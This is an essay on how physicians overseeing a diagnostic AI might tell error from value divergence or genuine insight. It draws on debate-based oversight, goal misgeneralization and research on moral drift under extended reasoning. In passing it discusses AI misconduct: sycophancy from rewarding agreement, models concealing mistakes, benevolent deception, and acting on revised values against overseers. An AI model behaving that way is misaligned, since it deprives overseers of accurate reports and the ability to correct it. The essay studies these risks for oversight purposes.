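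A judge can reject a bad argument without finding out what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of how people supervise AI record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. They built sets of worked solutions in medicine and four other fields, in which experts marked the errors, so that researchers can test whether a judge has found the real one. If the doctors think the AI is wrong, they should likewise name the faulty step, correct it and see whether the conclusion changes.

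Another model can help experts find flaws in the AI's explanation. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who read AI-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found alone. In debate, two AI agents argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, as researchers hope, an honest debater has the advantage. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single agent assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. In many of those experiments, the debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read and quoted it as evidence. A hospital could imitate this by requiring both debaters to quote the patient's file.

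Debate may work less well on hard cases. Recchia and colleagues note that an agent can recognize a pattern without being able to explain it. An AI that has seen thousands of scars on X-rays may judge one correctly but lose the debate to an opponent with a tidier argument. Training on debates could then teach it to prefer answers that are easy to defend. A dispute can also become so complicated that neither side can show the judge where the flaw is.

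A debate also cannot settle a difference in values. If both agents agree that the probability of pneumonia is 0.20 and argue only about whether a miss is three or nine times as bad as needless treatment, the judge's verdict will mainly reflect the judge's own weights. The verdicts are still useful, because if the factual arguments on both sides hold up and the judges remain split, the doctors have some evidence that they disagree in attitude.

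### Predictions that the experts would not have made

Experts came to respect AlphaGo's move 37 because of how the game went afterwards, without any explanation from the program. An AI that can explain itself can earn respect in a similar way by committing to a prediction that the experts think is unlikely.

If the shadow is an old scar, it should also appear on an X-ray taken two years ago at another hospital, which neither side has seen. Before requesting the image, the doctors write down their estimate, a 10% chance of finding the same shadow. They put the chance at 80% if the AI has real insight into this patient, but keep it at 10% if the AI has made an error, or if it shares their beliefs and differs only in its values.

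The table compares this test with the others. Each row starts from 0.60 for error, 0.25 for value divergence and 0.15 for insight, so the rows are alternatives and the doctors shouldn't multiply them together.

| What the doctors observe | Chance of it under error / value divergence / insight | Error | Value divergence | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation | 0.7 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
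| An unconvincing explanation | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| An argument that survives a capable opponent | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| The old X-ray shows the shadow | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| The old X-ray does not show it | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The X-ray makes the largest difference because the AI's fluency can't affect what is on it. The AI has to make a specific prediction before anyone sees the image, and it has to be one that the doctors would have expected to be wrong. If the AI had predicted only that the patient would feel better within a week, the doctors would have expected that too, and they would have learned nothing when it came true.

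### A proof that nobody has to find convincing

In mathematics, a computer can check an AI's proof, so readers don't have to judge whether its explanation is persuasive. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

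Nobody could be persuaded by reading 17 million lines, and nobody needed to be, because Lean checked the proof. Recchia and colleagues describe an ideal checking procedure as one that some argument can always pass if the answer is right, and that no argument can pass if the answer is wrong, however clever its author. A written explanation judged by people lacks the second property, while Lean comes very close to having it. In the terms used for the pneumonia patient, the chance of passing the check after an error falls from 0.7 to almost zero. Claude's motives and eloquence don't affect the result, and mathematicians only have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

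A computer could check part of the AI's argument against treatment in the same way. A short program can verify that the AI should not treat, given a probability of 0.20 and a ratio of 3 to 1. But the program takes both numbers as given, and the doctors disagree with the AI about at least one of them. The probability has to come from patient data, and the ratio from someone's judgment of how much each harm matters.

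## Conclusions that change with further reasoning

An AI can also agree with the experts at first, then disagree after reasoning for longer. Suppose the doctors ask whether they should count the harm to other people when deciding whether to give a patient antibiotics. Every course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, which will harm some future patients. The doctors think that a doctor at the bedside should do what is best for the patient and leave resistance to whoever writes the hospital's prescribing policy. The AI starts with the same view, but after many pages of reasoning, it concludes that the doctor should count future patients too.

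That conclusion changes its advice. (All numbers are illustrative.) At first the AI shares the doctors' 9-to-1 ratio, so it would treat a patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.20. It then adds 1.5 units of harm to future patients for every course of antibiotics, needed or not. Needless treatment now costs 2.5 units instead of 1. A miss costs 7.5 instead of 9, because leaving an ill patient untreated at least spares future patients their 1.5. The new threshold is

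$$t = \frac{1 + 1.5}{(1 + 1.5) + (9 - 1.5)} = \frac{2.5}{10} = 0.25$$

and the AI advises against treatment. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would find a ratio of 3 to 1 and suspect value divergence. The history raises a harder question. Value drift is value divergence that develops over time, away from the values the system was meant to have. Was the AI meant to have the doctors' verdict on antibiotics, or the concern for patients behind it?

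People who try to change their own values face a similar puzzle. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, points out that the new values must be either continuous or discontinuous with the old ones. If they are continuous, the person hasn't really changed, but if they are discontinuous, it is hard to see how the old values could have led to them.

### Changes in means, in aims and in application

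The AI could have reached a threshold of 0.25 without any change in what it ultimately wants. Perhaps it always cared about future patients but assumed that one more course of antibiotics made no difference to them, until reasoning about how bacteria spread raised its estimate of the harm. This is a change in means, and it rests on a belief that the doctors can check against laboratory data. They can detect the change by asking the AI to estimate the harm before and after the long reasoning.

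If the estimate was 1.5 all along and the AI only later began to count it, the AI's belief about resistance has not changed. The AI may have acquired a new final aim, the welfare of people it had ignored. Or it may have kept the principle that doctors must not harm patients and changed its mind about who counts as a patient.

Principles often need this kind of reinterpretation. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained to value transparency when that meant explaining its reasoning clearly. The AI later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect its internal processing. If it stops calling those explanations transparent, it has kept the principle but changed how it applies it.

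To tell whether the AI has adopted a new aim or applied an old one in a new way, the doctors can check its judgments in other cases. If the AI accepted before the long reasoning that a hospital may isolate an infectious patient to protect people who are not yet ill, then it already gave those people some weight, and its reasoning brought its view on antibiotics into line. If it rejected isolation then and accepts it now, the change goes well beyond one principle. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because deciding who counts as a patient is partly deciding whom to care for.

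### Three definitions of drift

Drift can mean any departure from the starting values, any change that reasons did not produce, or any change the overseers would reject after considering the same reasons. The table applies each definition to three ways the AI might have reached its view on antibiotics.

| What moved the AI | Any departure | Not produced by reasons | Overseers would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
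| Better data on how fast resistance spreads | Not drift, since only a belief changed | Not drift | Not drift, if they accept the data |
| Noticing that it already accepts isolating infectious patients | Drift, if the bedside rule was one of its values | Not drift | Drift only if they think the two cases differ |
| A hospital prompt that keeps repeating "protect our antibiotics" | Drift | Drift | Unclear, since they have no reasons to consider and may like the result |

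If every departure counts as drift, a reviewer can compare the AI's weights before and after without having to judge an argument. But starting values can contradict each other. If the AI's views on isolation and antibiotics really conflict, it has to give one up, and either revision would count as drift. Repairing a flaw left over from training would also count as drift.

Asking whether reasons produced the change deals with both problems, but someone then has to say what a reason is. In mathematics this is easy to get around. *Know When to Stop* (2026) defines "answer drift" as a reasoning trace that reaches the correct answer *a*\* at some point and ends on a different one:

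$$\hat a_K \neq a^* \quad\text{and}\quad \hat a_i = a^* \text{ for some } i < K$$

Here *â*<sub>1</sub> to *â*<sub>*K*</sub> are the answers the model commits to along the way. Nobody can supply *a*\* for the question about future patients.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. Those readers would say it had opened their eyes, while their friends might call it brainwashing. One possible criterion for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who can convince people of anything. Doctors can test for this by replacing the AI's argument with empty filler of the same length, as Huang and Zhang did with models' earlier answers. Carlsmith doubts that the criterion is enough, because a message can depend on its content and still mislead. The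 criterion could also include influences that few would call brainwashing, such as people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in.

Defining drift by the overseers' response lets the reviewer measure it, because the overseers can read the argument and say what they think. But what counts as drift then depends on who the overseers are. A stubborn panel would reject a sound correction, which would then be classified as drift, and a gullible panel would approve almost anything.

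### When two careful reasoners end in different places

Suppose a second AI, just as careful, considers the same arguments and keeps the doctors' view. The usual method in moral philosophy, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971, allows for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from considered judgments, those made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, then looks for principles that fit them and revises judgments or principles until they agree.

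In the narrow version of the method, a person's initial judgments change only slightly. Rawls and Norman Daniels favored a wide version, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points", and Rawls accepted that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. The AI's change of mind would therefore be a failure under the narrow version but might be a success under the wide one.

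Daniels added the condition that a background theory must have some support apart from the judgments it is supposed to justify. Doctors can check for this when they read the AI's reasoning. For example, the AI might defend its conclusion with the theory that medicine exists to serve the whole population. If its only evidence for that theory is that doctors ought to count future patients, the theory gives the conclusion no additional support.

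Rawls acknowledged that the judgments people start with, or the course of their reflection, might affect the conclusions they reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Scanlon advises retracing how two people reached different conclusions to find where their reasoning diverged. They may have started from different judgments, adjusted them differently later, or considered different principles. At each difference, one asks who decided better. One can accept that someone reflected conscientiously without thinking the result is justified. If neither person's reasoning contains a step that looks worse, Scanlon would say that the two views are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism.

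Some philosophers appeal instead to an ideal adviser. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith made a similar proposal about reasons for action in 1994, but he expected all fully rational people to converge, so on his view two reasoners who still differ can't both be fully rational. Railton's advisers to two people can give different advice without either being wrong, because what is good for one person may not be good for another.

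David Sobel objected that an adviser would have to know firsthand what many different lives are like, and that some lives look different to anyone who has experienced the others. There may be no single standpoint from which to compare them. Connie Rosati argued that a person changed enough to take in all that information might no longer be someone whose advice the original person had reason to follow. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends a world Carlsmith can't understand over one full of happy puppies. It is unclear whether that being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

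Carlsmith doubts there is always an answer. The facts alone don't determine the right way to idealize someone. The person's current preferences about how to be idealized may conflict or be mistaken, and appealing to the preferences of an idealized self is circular. He concludes that people have to choose how far to defer to any imagined adviser. But he thinks nearly all of a person's possible idealized selves might reject some options, such as torturing cats, while disagreeing about much else.

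### Whether moral insight is possible

A coherent set of values may still be a bad one. Sharon Street thinks a person's reasons depend on contingent starting values. She accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing people for fun and makes no mistake by his own standards. It would be very hard to become such a person, because all of his beliefs and attitudes would have to fit together. But if he is possible, an AI could reason without error and still reach monstrous conclusions, and two careful reasoners could disagree forever because they started with different values. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think instead that some moral conclusions follow from every coherent standpoint.

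In a related example, Derek Parfit describes a man who doesn't mind any agony as long as it falls on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) takes up Street's observation that, if his preferences flip at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. The AI that began with the doctors' view and the AI that finished without it conflict in much the same way. Each may be coherent, so the doctors can't use coherence alone to decide which to follow.

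For moral realists, Caligula is mistaken, and an AI could in principle see a moral truth that every expert had missed. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that if moral truth is objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will depart from human values only where those values fail to match the objective ones. This doesn't follow, because on the paper's own account moral agents are free to break moral rules. An AI could also try to find the moral truth and fail.

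Street also challenges realists to explain why we should think we are lucky enough to recognize the moral truth, if that truth is independent of us and coherent people could value anything at all. Realists can reply that this challenge treats every coherent set of values as equally likely to be correct, and that they don't have to consider Caligula's values as likely to be correct as their own.

Anti-realists can still accept a humbler kind of insight, which is insight into one's own values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit but fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and he sees no relevant difference between the two cases. Pointing this out shows him something about his own values. The AI that compares antibiotics with isolation may have done the same for the doctors. Realists and anti-realists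 can therefore both investigate whether the AI's conclusion follows from what the doctors already accept. If it doesn't, a realist may wonder whether the AI has found a truth that the doctors' values don't reflect, whereas an anti-realist sees only different values.

### How far to extrapolate

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the target to what most existing people would predictably want in common if their wishes were extrapolated in this way.

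Two of his measures apply to the doctors' dispute. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It is short if the person would readily agree once it was explained, medium if they would need long education and argument, and long if they would find the wish incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. If the doctors hear the isolation argument and agree within a minute, the AI has told them something close to what they already wanted. If they would need a year of philosophy seminars and half of them would still be unconvinced, the distance is medium and the spread is large.

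Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. He wanted an AI's caution to depend on the kind of advice. Distance and spread in an extrapolation should weaken a recommendation to act much faster than they weaken a warning against acting. Where extrapolations diverge, the AI should keep options open, and where they become too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer. On this approach, if two careful reasoners reach different conclusions, the AI has a reason not to choose between them.

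### Running the reasoning again

The easiest check is for the doctors to repeat the original question in fresh conversations, as they did to test whether the disagreement was stable, but let the AI reason at length each time. If it comes to count future patients in only about half of them, the conclusion that worried the doctors was close to random. This is a real possibility because answers tend to vary more as reasoning gets longer.

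Changing the order of the arguments tests whether the order affected the AI's conclusion. Besides the isolation argument, the doctors might make a trust argument, that patients who suspect their doctor of weighing them against strangers will stop coming. Half the conversations present the isolation argument first, and half present the trust argument first. If the AI's final view tends to follow whichever argument came last, that view is weak evidence of what its values imply. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, found that order and framing also affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

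An AI can give the same verdict when the answer options are reordered and still not judge well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own judgments of which arguments were better. They then changed the order of the answer options, which is a simpler test than changing the order of arguments. Training reduced the share of verdicts that flipped on ambiguous dilemmas from 14.3% to 6.6%, though putting four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced it to 2.1%. The trained model also accepted users' framing of their problems more often than before (7.5% against 5.2%), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When each side of the same conflict told the story, it still sided with both narrators in 44% of cases.

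The doctors can also start half the conversations with the bedside view and half with the opposing view, that a doctor should weigh all present and future patients equally. If both groups finish near 3 to 1, the starting position made little difference. If each stays near where it began, the AI is mostly defending the view it was given. The two groups might even swap positions, which would suggest that the AI finds fault with any view it examines for long enough.

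Finally, the doctors can put the same arguments to experts who have not followed the dispute. Each expert records a view before and after reading one argument. Some read the AI's argument without learning where it came from, and others read an equally polished argument for the opposite conclusion, as a control. If only the AI's argument changes the experts' views, they probably share the commitments it relies on. If neither does, the doctors can use Scanlon's method and ask each expert for the first step they would reject.

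### Why copies that converge show less

Suppose the doctors start with odds of 1 to 3 that the AI's conclusion follows from their own values. They judge that a careful reasoner would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if it follows and 40% if it doesn't. If one reasoner reaches it, the odds double. If five reach it independently, the odds grow by a factor of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, and the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.91. If the five are copies of one model and share all its weaknesses, either all of them reach the conclusion or none do, so their agreement only doubles the odds and raises the probability to 0.40.

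Real copies fall between these extremes, because random word choices make their reasoning differ a little, but their shared habits can be strong. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models explained their choices in nearly the same way across six quite different dilemmas, where people would vary more. Many restarts may therefore agree because they share a habit.

Letting the copies talk to each other makes the problem worse. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that considered moral cases alone with models that first discussed them in groups, and found the groups more utilitarian, meaning readier to accept harm to some people for a greater total benefit. If a panel of AIs agrees after discussion to count future patients, the agreement may reflect this usual shift in groups.

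Agreement among models from different developers is better evidence, though their training data overlaps. Agreement among human experts from different traditions who have never seen the AI's answer is better still. A moral realist can take even that agreement as evidence of a moral truth, while an anti-realist can take it as evidence that people have a lot in common. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) questions the assumption, which it finds behind many approaches to alignment, that there is a single deep truth about values to discover. Without that assumption, a failure to converge is not evidence that anyone reasoned badly.

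### What longer reasoning does to models' judgments

Experiments so far show modest changes in verdicts when models reason further. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first with reasoning off or at a minimum and then with it on. The majority verdict over three runs changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, while the ethical theory the model cited as its basis changed in 9% to 19%. A reviewer who tracked only the stated theory would therefore overestimate how much the verdicts changed. Some of the change is also noise, since verdicts differed between identical runs in up to 7 scenarios.

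Before reasoning, the five models all agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21. On those 21, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning. Agreement rose in ten scenarios, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. In four scenarios that had been unanimous, one model dissented after reasoning. Madur warns that the gain in agreement would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Agreement would probably also have risen somewhat on a second try even if reasoning did nothing, because the 21 scenarios were the ones where the models disagreed the first time. The reasoning was short, averaging 33 tokens (pieces of words) for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so these results can't be used to predict what a model would conclude after fifty pages of reasoning.

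A model's verdicts can be inconsistent even when it visibly deliberates more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four reasoning models who was at fault in everyday conflicts, using three question formats, and found that their verdicts still depended heavily on the format. Verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time when the reasoning included self-checking in all three, and 76.2% of the time when it included none. Hard cases may cause both the self-checking and the disagreement, so this difference doesn't show that self-checking makes verdicts less consistent.

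Reasoning can also bring a model back towards the values its developers intended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured drift in models further trained on partly harmful data. With 75% harmful data, the rate of well-behaved answers to questions involving self-interest was 21 percentage points lower when the model answered immediately, but only 5 points lower after 256 tokens of reasoning. A model trained on no harmful data also improved, from 84% without reasoning to 97% with the longest reasoning, so the gap narrowed partly because every model was near the top of the scale. A reviewer who tests only answers given after reasoning could miss drift that appears in immediate answers.

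*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that acted against their own moral judgment when they had an incentive to do so. Asking them to think about what was at stake moved their choices back towards that judgment, more than a request of the same length to restate the situation did. This looks like a change in how well the models apply their values, since they made the judgment first and their actions then shifted towards it.

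*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning shifted models' value profiles towards self-enhancement (values such as power and achievement) and conservation (security and tradition), and that the direction depended on whether the model had been through alignment training. This may not conflict with the studies of choices in scenarios, since a value profile is a different measurement. Together, though, the results rule out any simple claim that reasoning makes models better or worse.

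There is much less evidence on whether reasoning brings models closer to people. Madur collected no human answers. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models with two rounds of human votes, labelled with psychologists' terms for quick intuition and slow deliberation. When the prompt described the consequences, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the quick votes in 80% of cases and the slow ones in 81%. The comparison didn't vary how long the model reasoned, and the doctors would need an experiment that did.

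### Whether endorsed change should count as drift

Suppose the doctors read the AI's argument, compare it with their own policy on isolation, and agree. It would be odd to call this drift, because they would be treating the AI as defective for an improvement they have just adopted themselves. An AI that could never depart from its starting values could never teach them anything about ethics. Fixed values also go out of date as circumstances change, as the example of transparency shows. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the repeated cycles of criticism and revision in training to the adjustments in Rawls's method, a comparison that only makes sense if some revisions are improvements.

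The first reason to count the change as drift is that the AI's own endorsement of it is almost worthless. As Carlsmith notes, someone who brainwashed a person into wanting only paperclips could easily make them grateful for it too. Training an AI until its self-criticism and its conclusions agree doesn't help. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, points out that such training might improve the reasoning or might just teach the AI to approve of whatever it already concludes.

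The overseers' endorsement counts for more, but it can fail gradually. If the AI's ratio moves from 9:1 to 7:1, then 5:1, then 3:1, the doctors may approve every step, each time comparing it with the last one. The doctors who set the original ratio might have rejected the full change from 9:1 to 3:1. Reviewers should therefore compare the new values with the starting ones, and some of the reviewers should be people who took no part in the earlier discussions.

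A more radical answer is to exempt some values from revision through reflection. *Position* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness. It argues that an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would endorse some benevolent deception, whereas the floor would forbid this whatever humanity might want. The floor would also block justified exceptions. That drawback may be acceptable for honesty, because overseers who can't trust what an AI tells them can't assess its other changes either. It is much harder to accept for the bedside rule on antibiotics, which thoughtful doctors already dispute.

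An overseer's rejection doesn't prove that the AI made an error. Agolli considers an AI whose conclusions a generally reliable critic can veto, and points out that the critic may still be unreliable in the cases where the two disagree, since the AI may have used information that the critic lacked. Agolli proposes that the criticism trigger checks, qualifications or delay without automatically deleting the conclusion.

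The same division of labor would suit the doctors. They can log every departure from the starting ratio as a change that needs review, because departures are easy to measure and the AI can't argue to have them left out. They can keep the word "drift" for changes that the restarts, reordered arguments and outside experts fail to support. Until that review is over, the AI's confidence in its new view doesn't justify acting against its overseers.

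## Choosing a response when the cause is uncertain

When the doctors told the AI to assume a probability of 0.20, it still refused to treat. Given that result, the probability is 0.34 that it made a reasoning error, 0.57 that its values diverge from theirs and 0.09 that it has superior insight. More tests might change those figures, but the hospital has to decide what to do with the AI in the meantime because patients keep arriving.

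An AI that has made an error needs better information or more training. For example, if it learned an outdated recovery rate, the hospital's own records may be enough to correct it. An AI with different values needs its objective changed, for instance by adding the doctors' 9-to-1 ratio to its instructions. It also needs tighter limits on what it can do without approval until tests show the change worked. If the AI has an insight, the doctors should test its claim on patients with known outcomes and change their own practice if it holds up.

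### What each wrong diagnosis costs

The table shows how much harm each response would do for each possible cause. The numbers are illustrative and include any harm done by the right response.

| True cause | Treated as error | Treated as value divergence | AI's view adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | **1.** The doctors find the mistake and correct it. | **4.** The hospital restricts a useful system and changes weights that were fine, while the mistake remains. | **10.** The doctors copy the mistake, and patients go untreated. |
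| Value divergence | **20.** The AI becomes more capable and keeps its different aims. | **2.** The hospital resets the objective and limits the AI while checking. | **20.** The AI's weights replace the doctors', who think they have learned a fact. |
| Superior insight | **5.** Training removes a true belief. | **5.** The doctors dismiss a true belief as a difference in values. | **0.** Patients get better care. |

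Two cells in the table have a loss of 20. When the doctors adopt the AI's view, they at least know they have changed their practice, and a rise in missed pneumonia may make them reconsider. Treating value divergence as error is more dangerous because the evidence that reaches the doctors will seem to show the remedy is working.

Suppose an AI underestimates the risk of pneumonia in some patients and also treats missing a case as only three times as bad as treating someone needlessly. It disagrees with the doctors about 200 patients in 1,000, 140 of them because of its false beliefs and 60 because of how it weighs the two mistakes. The doctors attribute the disagreements to reasoning error and retrain the AI on the missing facts. Disagreements fall by 70%, to 60, so the doctors conclude they were right about the cause and let the AI decide without review.

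The other 60 patients all have a probability of pneumonia between 0.10 and 0.25, and the AI treats none of them. If their average probability is 0.15, nine have pneumonia. By the doctors' weights, leaving all 60 untreated causes 81 units of harm, while treating them all would have caused 51. The AI now makes these decisions without supervision, and its better record on other patients makes people less likely to check them.

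### Failures of capability and failures of goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

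"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that suffers a capability failure, in which it dies or gets stuck. A capability failure can cause accidents, but an agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach much worse outcomes. In the paper's coin example, the agent's score doesn't reveal the problem, because running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in training.

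Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, because running right no longer earned the reward in those levels. More practice on the original levels would not have helped. For the doctors, the equivalent of moving the coin is to include patients for whom a 9-to-1 ratio and a 3-to-1 ratio lead to different decisions.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an AI that plans using one component to predict each action's results and another to score them. Better predictions will probably reduce capability failures. But if the scoring is biased, they can increase goal failures, because the AI then plans more competently towards the wrong result.

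Telling the two failures apart requires evidence of what the AI can do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines a failure as one of goal only if the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires. Doctors can check for these capabilities with the earlier test that states both the 9-to-1 ratio and a probability. An AI that passes has them, so its usual decisions need another explanation.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. Write *τ* for a sequence of situations and actions. They compare how likely *τ* is if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward with how likely it is if it comes from a device that follows fixed responses. A policy has a goal failure if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

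$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

Someone has to assume which rewards and devices are plausible before calculating either side. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also leaves that choice open, so the doctors still have to make assumptions about the AI when they use the formal test.

Later work also suggests that the same remedy can reduce both failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and sometimes wrongly believe they can reach them. Correcting those beliefs helps the agents pursue their targets more competently and makes them less likely to choose bad ones. If disagreements drop after the doctors supply facts, the cause could therefore have been either failure, or both.

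Developers have not settled on a classification either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks. It recommended checking what the user wants and asking questions to address misaligned goals, and avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty to address execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose. The October 2026 version groups both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the distinction was worth keeping. However, "misaligned goals" also included misunderstanding a request, so the old boundary did not exactly separate values from beliefs.

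### Punishing an honest mistake

The doctors can also make the opposite mistake, by mistaking an AI's false belief for bad values. The AI that shares their 9-to-1 ratio, for example, wrongly puts this patient's probability of pneumonia at 0.05. If the hospital decides that the AI doesn't care enough about missed pneumonia, it might raise the penalty for a miss until the AI chooses to treat. That takes a ratio above 19 to 1, because the threshold has to fall below 0.05.

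The fix seems to work because the disputed patient now gets antibiotics, but the AI still has its false belief and now also has weights that nobody at the hospital holds. When it correctly puts another patient's probability at 0.07, it will recommend treatment that the doctors consider unnecessary. Correcting its beliefs later will make the excess treatment worse.

Restricting an AI can also do harm. A hospital that stops using the AI for all chest infections because of one wrong recovery rate loses its help with every patient it would have judged correctly. Also, if developers treat admitted mistakes as signs of bad values, training could teach a model to conceal its mistakes. This is a conjecture, but it gives reviewers a reason to reward an AI for reporting an error, even while they correct the error.

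### Training an insight away

The simplest way to reduce disagreement is to reward the AI for agreeing with the experts. Suppose, as in the earlier example about accuracy, that the AI is right on 80 of 100 factual questions and the experts are right on 90. If their errors are independent, there are eight questions on which the AI is right and the experts are wrong. A developer then trains the AI until it always gives the experts' answer.

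| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI gets right | 80 | 90 |
| Disagreements with the experts | 26 | 0 |
| Experts' 10 mistakes on which the AI is right | 8 | 0 |

The training makes the AI more accurate and ends the disputes, so it is a success by the usual measures, but the experts can no longer learn anything from the AI's agreement. Before the training, someone who investigated all 26 disagreements could have found eight of the experts' ten mistakes.

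The AI might also learn to predict what the experts will say without changing the belief it acts on elsewhere. Rewarding agreement encourages the AI to tell people what it thinks they want to hear, which the October 2026 Model Spec warns against, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Developers can reduce the danger by rewarding answers that match later outcomes, where these exist. They can also exclude from training the cases in which the AI was right and the experts turned out to be wrong, then test the AI on those cases after training. If it now repeats the experts' mistakes, the training has removed knowledge along with errors.

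### The cheapest response at the current odds

The doctors compare the three responses by multiplying the cost in each cell by the probability of the corresponding cause, then adding up each column. The totals use unrounded probabilities.

| Response | If error (0.34) | If value divergence (0.57) | If insight (0.09) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as error | 1 | 20 | 5 | 12.2 |
| Treat as value divergence | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.9 |
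| Adopt the AI's view | 10 | 20 | 0 | 14.9 |

Treating the case as value divergence has by far the lowest expected loss. Its worst-case loss is also the lowest, at 5 compared with 20 for either alternative, so doctors who distrust the probabilities have another reason to choose it.

Value divergence doesn't have to be the most likely cause for this response to be best. Insight adds the same cost of 5 whether the doctors treat the case as error or as value divergence, so it can be set aside in comparing those two. If *v* is the probability of value divergence among the remaining possibilities, treating the case as value divergence is cheaper when

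$$4(1-v) + 2v < (1-v) + 20v$$

which is true whenever *v* is above 3/21, or about 0.14. At the current odds, *v* is about 0.63.

The 20 is the least certain number in the table, and the result depends heavily on it. It might be lower for an AI that can only give advice on coughs. Replacing 20 with *L* in the error column changes the break-even point to 3 / (*L* + 1).

| Cost of treating value divergence as error | Expected cost of treating as error | Expected cost of treating as value divergence | Break-even probability of value divergence |
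|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.75 |

At the current probabilities, the decision changes only if the cost is below about 3.8. At the starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the threshold would be 9.2. Hospital staff who can't agree on the exact cost may therefore still agree on what to do.

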